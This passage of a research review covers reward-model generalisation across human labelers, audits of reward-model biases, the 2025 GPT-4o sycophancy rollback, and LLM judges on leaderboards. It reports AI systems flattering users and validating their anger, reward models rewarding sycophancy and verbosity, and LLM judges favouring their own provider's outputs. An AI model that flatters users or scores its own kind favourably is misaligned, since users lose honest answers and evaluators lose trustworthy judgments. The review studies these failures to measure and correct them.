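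The model may have learned this from the crowdworkers, who often preferred replies containing links that didn't work. The researchers had not expected the crowdworkers to check facts. But the researchers suggest another explanation for the worst error, which is that a person had written the misleading answer and the model had trained only on answers from AI systems.

### Holding out some of the labelers

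In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested how well reward models predict the preferences of labelers whose judgments were not in the training data. They had hired about 40 contractors to compare answers from InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and related models. They split the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons from four groups, tested it on those from the fifth, and rotated until each group had been the test group. They repeated the procedure with three random starting points.

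The models predicted the choices of their training labelers 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance with the held-out group. They would have lost much more of it if they had mostly learned habits peculiar to the training groups.

The drop might overstate the difference between the groups. The paper describes the higher figure as accuracy on labelers "in their training set", but does not specify whether the pairs were also used in training. If some were, the models may have memorized their labels.

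However, the test was easy to pass. Each model learned from about 32 people, so one person's unusual taste had little influence on it. Two of them could have had quite different standards without causing a large drop. All 40 labelers had also passed the same screening test, read the same instructions and used the same chat room, so the held-out group would share any preference that the screening or instructions gave the others.

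Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate set of labelers through the same suppliers but without the screening test. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labelers. They rated the finished AI systems rather than testing the reward model, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. This result is weaker evidence than the five-group test because the systems differed enough for people with different tastes to notice. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and describe InstructGPT as aligned to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

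### New people or new text

Judges hired less uniformly may disagree more. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which feminist activists, antiracist activists and amateurs all labeled hate speech differently, and notes that definitions of hate speech vary widely between countries. A reward model trained on one of these groups' labels could lose much more accuracy when tested on another's than Ouyang and colleagues' models did.

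But a reward model can also lose accuracy on another population's data because the questions and answers are unfamiliar. In a small study, Padmakumar and colleagues tested a public reward model on 25 pairs from each of six datasets, with the same three people judging all 150 pairs. The correlation between the model's predictions and the human estimates was 0.73 on the four datasets used to train the model and 0.38 on the other two, PRISM and UltraFeedback.

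That fall happened without a change of judges. Results also varied greatly across datasets, from 0.97 on Anthropic's dialogues to 0.25 on UltraFeedback, and 25 pairs give only a rough estimate. To learn whether a model favors the preferences of one country or profession over another's, researchers need people from both groups to judge the same pairs.

### Scoring a model against everyone

When people disagree, no classifier can agree with all of them, but a test set that keeps only the majority's label hides this limit. A classifier that always predicts the majority label scores 100%, even if 40% of people disagree with it on every item. Gordon and colleagues developed a correction that instead scores the classifier by how many people would agree with each of its decisions.

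They first try to remove inconsistency. A person's primary label is the one they would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering it. If people contradict themselves at a rate r, and each judgment has the same chance e of departing from the primary label, then

r = 2e(1 − e), so e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

On toxic comments where just over half the judges agreed, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes e about 0.176. If 60% of the labels on such a comment say "toxic", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

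(0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

The same step undoes random flips in preference labels. (The paper's worked example instead gives 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% discarded, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Gordon and colleagues then draw several labels for each item from the corrected shares and score the classifier against all of them.

The table shows the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on four tasks. On the usual majority labels, every figure would be 100%.

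| Task | Against all the original labels | After removing estimated inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Object in a picture | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The correction also has a large effect on toxicity classifiers. Researchers usually report their AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a toxic comment higher than an acceptable one. The best published classifier scored 0.95, but after the correction even a perfect predictor of the majority label would score 0.73. A classifier that Gordon and colleagues trained fell from 0.97 to 0.73, and the share of toxic comments it caught fell from 83% to 50%.

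The corrected figures are uncertain. When Gordon and colleagues estimated inconsistency from patterns across judges instead of from repeated judgments, the best possible AUROC for toxic comments rose from 0.73 to 0.81. In a check on 577 comments that some people had labeled at least three times, the correction moved the measured accuracy only 27% of the way toward the figure based on those people's most frequent labels.

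Developers usually test a reward model against one person's label per pair, so disagreement between people lowers its reported accuracy. They can raise that accuracy by leaving out difficult pairs. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, and Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models using only labels that the labelers were confident about. Both are sensible ways to reduce noise, but the resulting scores measure accuracy on the clearer choices.

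Gordon and colleagues' method could help separate noise from lasting disagreement in preference data. Suppose 10% of judges hold the opposite view from the majority, and every judge mistakenly labels against their own view 8% of the time. A model that has learned the majority's view will match 84% of the labels and 90% of the judges' primary preferences. No single score can match the preferences of both the majority and the remaining 10%.

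### Training on one judge and scoring with another

A stricter test would use the role swap that Roegiest and colleagues applied to search classifiers. Two judges would label the same training pairs. Researchers would train a separate reward model on each judge's labels, then score both models against both judges' labels on new pairs. Each judge would also label some of the new pairs twice.

A careless judge lowers every model's score. Researchers can use the repeats to estimate how often each judge slips, and then correct a model's accuracy the way Gordon and colleagues correct the shares of labels.

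In the invented example below, judge A repeats 82% of choices and judge B repeats 68%, so they choose against their own standards 10% and 20% of the time. The model trained on A's labels matches A's standard on 85% of pairs, and the model trained on B's labels matches B's standard on 80%. In the second case, the judges' standards conflict on 20% of pairs. Corrected accuracy is in brackets.

| Judges' standards | Judge who scores | Model trained by A | Model trained by B |
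|---|---|---|---|
| Same | A | 78% (85%) | 74% (80%) |
| Same | B | 71% (85%) | 68% (80%) |
| Different | A | 78% (85%) | 64% (68%) |
| Different | B | 63% (71%) | 68% (80%) |

In the first case, a researcher who trained only on A and held out B as a judge would see a drop from 78% to 71% and might conclude that the model had learned A's idiosyncrasies. The correction removes this drop because it came entirely from B's carelessness. In the second case, each model does best with its own judge both before and after correction.

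The correction assumes that slips are unrelated to the model's errors, but both probably cluster on close pairs, so researchers should also compare the results separately for close and clear pairs. They would need a fairly large test set. If the two models disagree on a third of the pairs, 1,000 pairs give a margin of error of about 3.6 points on the difference between their scores. Training several models on each judge's labels would show how much the models vary by chance. Testing on subjects absent from the training data would show whether a judge's taste carries over to new topics, which the search experiments could not show.

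None of the studies described here ran this test. Ouyang and colleagues came closest, but they held out groups rather than comparing individuals, reported only average accuracies, and did not measure how often labelers repeated their own choices. Anthropic trained two preference models on separate halves of its data to check whether a language model trained against one would also score well on the other. Anthropic describes splitting the dataset, not the crowdworkers.

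Anthropic may already have had enough labels from single judges to try it. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of its data. If that share held for its first 86,000 comparisons, they labeled about 3,400 each on average. Ziegler and colleagues needed only about 5,000 choices, each among four texts, to train a model for tone, though judging helpfulness is harder. But the crowdworkers had mostly labeled different conversations, so Anthropic would still have needed pairs of them to judge the same replies, and to judge some of those replies twice.

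## Audits of reward models for length, style and other artifacts

When judges disagree about what matters most to them, a reward model trained on their choices may learn something that hardly matters to any of them. Imagine that half the judges like a formal tone, which adds 2 points to an answer's score for them, while the other half dislike it and take off 2 points. All of them slightly favor longer answers, by 0.3 points. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these choices:

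| Comparison | Judges who like formality | Judges who dislike it | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose formal over informal, same length | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Choose long over short, same tone | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Choose long and informal over short and formal | 15% | 91% | 53% |

A model trained on the pooled choices gives tone no weight and length a small positive weight, so it always scores the longer answer higher, even though every judge cares almost seven times as much about tone as about length. The disagreement removes from the model the tone preference that would usually have outweighed length, but it doesn't make any judge like long answers more.

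The example shows only that disagreement could cause length bias in real reward models. Judges may simply like long answers, and where they disagree about length, as they often do, length could cancel out too. Audits address the earlier question of which features a finished reward model responds to.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. All four models were trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset.

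The researchers had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add one feature, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting were present in both. Comparing the scores of ordinary long and short answers would not reveal much, because the long ones might contain more useful information. The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the human label. For vagueness, the judges were three of the researchers, because the questions were about language technology.

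The reward models scored the longer version higher 60% of the time, while the human majority chose it 34% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The reward models scored the more structured version higher about 90% of the time, but the human majority chose it about as often. The reward models favored the sycophantic version slightly less than people did. Three commercial language models used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

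Across the five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. The conflict rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness. The rate for jargon is about what we would expect if the models' choices were unrelated to the human ones.

The conflict rate is less reliable than the overall percentages because the human judges often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people voting by coin toss would average 75%. The judges scored 72% on length and 74% on sycophancy, so another panel of three might have chosen differently on many of those pairs. People chose the longer version only about a third of the time, and that overall rate is firmer evidence than any single majority vote.

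To trace the biases, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models amplify small imbalances in the labels. This explanation fits jargon fairly well but not length. They found that the link between length and human preference was about the same in the training data as in their new judgments, where people mostly chose the shorter answer. The models therefore probably didn't learn to favor length from a simple imbalance in the labels.

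The researchers also tried to repair the models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the models further on these new pairs. The average conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in how often models favor it, in points | Change in conflict with people, in points | 95% confidence interval for the change in conflict |
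|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clear. The new pairs always place the feature in the worse answer, so they train the model to penalize it even where people don't. That may be why conflict seemed to rise for structure, which people liked, and for sycophancy, which the models had never over-rewarded.

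### Newer models and new biases

For years, audits usually found that reward models favored long answers. Developers responded by removing that preference from their training data, and some newer models favor short answers instead.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An older model, based on DeBERTa, barely distinguished the short correct answers from the wrong ones but usually scored the padded correct answers above the wrong ones. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above it.

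A simple correlation between length and score could have hidden this penalty. On a general benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, still gave longer answers somewhat higher scores, with a correlation of 0.27, but longer answers may well have been better there. The mathematics test could detect the penalty because padding made answers longer without changing whether they were correct.

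All five models also penalized hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without a hedge.

To test whether a model favors answers that agree with the user, the researchers kept only questions on which it gave the correct answer the highest score. They then added a suggestion from the user to each question, sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

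| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Over 99% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

An unbiased model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa often abandoned the correct answer even when the user had suggested it, so part of its problem was sensitivity to any change in the question. AllenAI-Llama-8B fits the usual idea of sycophancy better, since it agreed nearly always with users who were right and more than half the time with users who were wrong.

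Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. For hedging, for example, they calculated the difference between a model's average internal representations of hedged and direct answers, then removed that direction before the model computed its score. The method worked fairly well for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. It failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

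Reward models can also favor style over the human choice when they score ordinary chatbot answers. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test from votes on a public chatbot comparison site, using pairs of answers where style and the human choice conflicted. Five reward models matched the human choice on 20% to 51% of these pairs, averaging 33%. Adjusting only the final layer of each model raised the lowest score from 20% to 56%.

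These low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the pairs. If people usually prefer the better-formatted answer, a test made up of exceptions will contain an unusually large share of accidental clicks and odd judgments. A model that had learned the typical preference perfectly would still score poorly on that test.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful fix from one that strengthens another bias. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported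 enough evidence to tell the difference.

### Finding features without guessing them first

Every test so far required someone to suspect a feature in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find features in the preference data itself:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's.
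2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair.
3. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in plain words. The researchers discard descriptions that don't hold up on other pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

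The regression used only the features and achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers excluded mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, so the result provides little evidence about how well the method would explain choices that depend on accuracy.

The table shows some of the features they found. LMArena is a public site where users compare chatbots, and Community Alignment is a dataset in which one language model wrote four answers to each prompt, with the answers meant to reflect different values.

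| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

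In the last result, judges were probably rejecting irrelevant answers rather than expressing hostility to environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, and three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down sustainability even when it is relevant, which would be an artifact of the answers the developers chose to compare.

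LMArena users strongly favored an informal tone, while PRISM participants strongly disfavored it. Preferences about formatting varied much less, and structured answers did better across the datasets. Developers often combine datasets like these, which creates conditions close to those in the tone-and-length example, with formatting in place of length. Movva and colleagues did not train a model on such a mixture to test whether formatting gains influence when the preferences about tone cancel out. A model might also keep those preferences from cancelling out by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from.

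One audit tested whether changing labels would change a reward model. On LMArena, the feature for refusals often marked pairs in which one answer refused a harmful request and users chose the one that complied. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these labels and retrained the model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its performance on other tests hardly changed. Only the labels differed, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

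*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a sparse autoencoder inside it. One internal feature responds to structured calculations and programming, and another to privacy and responsible communication. These features show what the model represents, whereas an autoencoder trained on the dataset shows what the model could have learned from the choices.

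### The same labels, different values

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed that a reward model's scores can depend on the language model it is built on, even when the human labels are identical.

One study had ten public reward models, based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored "Freedom". Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models tended to favor words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models words about relationships.

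Next they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training on the Skywork data but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after training on 100,000 pairs.

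The Llama and Gemma models learned from the same choices, so the gap between them must come from the base models or from how they responded to training, not from the judges. The main limitation is that the test used one-word answers. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work with similar results for somewhat longer answers, but they did not measure how often the gap would change a choice between two full replies.

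### Do raters like "delve"?

Language models became known for overusing words such as "delve", "intricate" and "meticulous", which soon spread into academic papers, talks and podcasts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on unusual vocabulary, that people had used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), GPT-4.1 used verbs meaning "emphasize" more often than human writers did in 24 of 34 languages.

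A common explanation for ChatGPT's frequent use of words like "delve" is that human raters liked them. An early test, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), was inconclusive. In pairs of abstracts built around "delve", people leaned toward the one without such words, perhaps because they already associated "delve" with AI.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared versions of Llama 3.2 from before and after training on human feedback. They had both versions continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The later version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, up from 4, and "nuanced" 51 times, up from 0.6. It used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version did, and 813 of those were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts. The two versions differed in other ways, including training to follow instructions,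 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

Juzek and Ward then tested people's preferences directly. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the raters AI companies often hire. Participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts matched for length, where one abstract in each pair had many of the overused words and the other had few. Excluding careless participants left 4,039 choices, of which 52.4% favored the version with more overused words.

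Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though the same people judged the same 30 pairs. They also report a regression that accounts for this repetition, but its very strong result comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%, the value for no preference. The regression's standard error of about 1.6 points gives a range of roughly 49% to 56%, which includes 50%.

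The individual words don't fit the explanation very well either. "Nuanced" had the largest relative increase, yet participants chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. The researchers did not test "delve" because they had removed 21 of the best-known AI words to avoid a backlash.

Training could amplify a slight preference into a large effect, but the numbers are hard to reconcile with that explanation. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.1. Even with a weak penalty (k = 10 in the earlier formula), that lead would make an answer only 2.6 times as common. "Nuanced" became more than 80 times as common, though that figure is imprecise because the earlier version hardly ever used the word.

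Human feedback remains a plausible cause, but it isn't clear whose taste would be responsible. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may be younger than the critics of these words, speak different varieties of English, or take certain words as a quick sign of quality in unfamiliar text. It is also unclear why language models overuse the "not X but Y" construction. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) considers human feedback the likely main cause but acknowledges that this is an inference from research on single words.

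### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

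The GPT-4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update because of the users' response.

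Testing the model on new judges therefore did not catch the problem, because the test users seem to have shared the taste that the thumbs-up ratings rewarded. OpenAI's written standard for its models discourages sycophancy, but the company recognized the problem only after the release, during two days of monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. As in the tone-and-length example, a fairly weak preference may have gained influence when a stronger signal lost some. But OpenAI attributed the change to how it had combined its reward signals and did not mention disagreement among users. It also called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the user ratings alone.

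### Shared tastes, personal habits and biases no judge holds

The same feature could enter a reward model in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

If most judges share a taste for a feature, people who had no part in the training should favor it about as often as the model does. Bharadwaj and colleagues found this to be true of structure. A developer who considers the taste harmful, as OpenAI did with sycophancy, has to overrule the judges, because hiring more people like them would reinforce it.

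If a reward model learned a habit from a few judges, the habit should weaken when the developer trains it without their labels. Finding such a habit requires knowing who made each choice, which the Community Alignment dataset records. Movva and colleagues used the dataset to estimate how much annotators differed on each feature. They differed most on whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most annotators disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. This minority probably had little effect on the pooled result, but a minority that supplied most of the labels could set the model's preference for everyone.

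*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) examined the extreme case of a single judge. It fitted a reward model to the choices of one AI system, Gemma, which was instructed to follow a set of written principles. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the principles explicitly discourage it. The researchers could see this because their model scored answers on named qualities. They could also forbid a positive weight for any quality they considered undesirable.

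Replacing the judges should not remove a bias that none of them holds, but changing something else may. Better judges would not close the gap between "Love" and "Freedom", which depended on the base model, or remove the apparent dislike of sustainability, which probably depended on which answers the developers had generated. They also would not solve the problem in Wu's experiment, where scores became more closely linked to length as random flips destroyed the information in the labels.

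A reward model may favor a feature for more than one reason. With formatting, for example, people may like some of it, a few prolific judges may like a great deal of it, and the base model may already favor it. Features can also act together. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that individual features such as length had weak effects on reward models trained on HH-RLHF, but that interactions between features influenced what the models learned.

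### Testing whether disagreement is the cause

Audits can show that a reward model depends on a feature, especially when they change only that feature. They rarely show that disagreement between judges caused the dependence. In the tone-and-length example, a model trained only on judges who like formality would also score the longer of two equally formal answers higher, so an audit that changed only length would get the same result from it as from the model trained on all the judges.

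The two models differ when length conflicts with tone. The model trained only on judges who like formality scores a short formal answer above a long informal one, while the model trained on both groups does the reverse. A researcher could run this test with real judges by finding a feature that divides them, such as whether an answer uses paragraphs or lists, and having both groups label the same pairs of answers. The researcher would then train one reward model on each group's labels and a third on an equal mixture, using the same base model and number of labels for all three. If disagreement makes reward models give more weight to length, length should override the divisive feature more often in the third model than in either of the others.

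None of the audits described here made this comparison. Community Alignment's annotator records could help researchers find the two groups, but they would probably need new labels from both groups on the same answers.

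## Rankings of AI systems under different judges, and the effect of optimisation

Rankings of search systems usually stay the same when the judges change, while rankings of chatbots depend more on who the judges are. But even a perfectly stable ranking would be weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train on, because training pushes a system towards the answers with the highest scores, including those scored highly by mistake.

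### How stable are chatbot leaderboards?

The best-known ranking comes from Arena (formerly LMArena), which fits a Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes. The model gives one score to each system rather than to each answer.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the top-ranked system. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes moved the second-placed version of GPT-4 past the first-placed one. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to systems ranked 43rd and 45th.

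This is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately picked the most influential votes and the two versions were almost tied. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. They attribute this robustness to the expert judges and the question design, but MT-bench also compares only six systems, which may be further apart in strength.

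Replacing one group of judges with another is closer to what Voorhees did at TREC. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two unnamed systems at once and choose between them. Across 28 systems, a system's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Two unrelated rankings of 28 systems would differ by about 9.3 places on average, so the groups mostly agreed.

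Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% chance of being the best system overall. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth. Participants chose their own topics, so differences in topic may explain part of the age gap.

The PRISM ratings come from a wider population, 1,500 people in 75 countries according to *PRISM-X* (2026). *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports larger shifts in rank. For example, one Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and one Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. Rankings also changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial topics but not when people could discuss anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

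Some reported shifts in ranking are probably noise. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) ranked 52 systems separately for each language family, using about 89,000 Arena votes. The five overall leaders moved by 5 to 14 places on average. But the analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two comparisons per system.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked systems separately for 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between a user's Bradley–Terry ranking and the overall one was only 0.04, but rankings that used Elo, a rating formula from chess, tended to follow the overall order. Since the result depends so much on the formula, the low correlation may be due more to how few votes each person cast than to differences in taste.

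### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model as the judge. Like a secondary assessor, it works from the text of a request that someone else wrote.

Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, had GPT-4o label passages from TREC search collections in several ways and compared the resulting system rankings with the official ones for 2019, 2020 and 2021. When GPT-4o graded passages on TREC's four-point scale, the rank correlation (tau) was 0.92, 0.89 and 0.89, about as high as when one human panel replaces another. The least successful method had a tau of 0.69 in one of the three years.

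The method that best matched people on individual passages did not produce the best system rankings. In this method, GPT-4o chose the more relevant of two passages, and it agreed with the human order on 91% of pairs that combined a best-graded passage with an irrelevant one. The resulting system rankings had taus of 0.91, 0.85 and 0.82.

Results for chatbots are less consistent. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 Arena comparisons between nine systems. Each model judged every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed. They had predicted that the median tau with the human ranking would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

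In the table, "own-provider preference" is how much more a judge favored its own company's systems than other companies' systems, after subtracting the human voters' preferences. There was a clear human preference in 23 pairs of systems, and the last column counts the pairs among these where up to 100 verdicts did not reliably reproduce that preference.

| Judge | Tau with human ranking | Pairs of systems reversed, out of 36 | Own-provider preference, in points | Pairs not settled |
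|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | −14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | +19 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | +13 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | +17 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | −4 | 16 |

For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts per pair were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs. For the other three judges, more verdicts often didn't help, which suggests that these judges differ consistently from human voters in a way that averaging cannot remove. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

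Opus and Sonnet are stronger models than Haiku but agreed less with the voters. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than to presentation, though they did not test this. If so, which model is the better judge depends on whether the target concept is popularity or accuracy.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much a model's measured agreement with humans depends on the choice of panel. On the same 1,600 summaries, one language model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the model's scores did, so the two panels seem to have applied different standards.

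On some tasks, a language model can stand in for a typical human judge. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge followed the group's average rating more closely than 29 of 36 people did, and about as closely as the average of two people's ratings. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) classed 27 of 54 language models as reaching human-level agreement, on material where people agreed unusually well (an average kappa of 0.80).

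Agreement between language models is weaker evidence. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal tasks, four language models ranked systems almost identically, with an average tau of 0.91. But *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three language models agreed on which setup worked best, though none of their scores had a rank correlation above 0.33 with the human average. In Arena's own study, as Han and Kim describe it, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time even when all twelve language models chose the same answer. Each comparison had only one human vote, so careless voting may explain some of the disagreement.

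### Circularity and preference leakage

A language model used as a judge may favor systems that resemble it. In a search evaluation, a system that uses a language model to reorder its results can score well partly because the judge assesses relevance in the same way. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite one experiment that found this bias, and another in which adding the query's words or a statement of relevance to a passage could lead a language model to label it relevant. Gienapp and colleagues warn against building their labeling models into a search system because of the same circularity.

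According to Arena (2026), AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people prefer those answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, warn that many measurements confuse this bias with ability, since a model that writes better answers should prefer them. Comparing the model's choices with human votes on the same answers helps separate the two, but only if the voters can recognize the better answer.

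The bias can also pass to a different system through training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied judges related to the model that generated a system's training data. The two could be the same model, one could derive from the other, or both could belong to the same family. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained smaller student models on each set of answers, and had those three models judge contests between the students.

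The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared, as a percentage of that average. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40% of the time when Gemini is. Each student then wins 60% under its own teacher and 50% on average, so the score is 20%.

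| Teachers compared | Score with Mistral-7B students | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The measure compares two judges, so it cannot detect a preference they share. GPT-4o and Llama could therefore both have been biased despite their near-zero scores. Both high-scoring combinations include Gemini, which may have had a more distinctive style. The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the related teacher.

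### Averaging cancels taste, but selection seeks it out

A calculation shows why a score can rank systems well but be a poor guide for training. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the sum of two independent parts, one for the target concept and one for the judge's personal taste, each with a standard deviation of 1.

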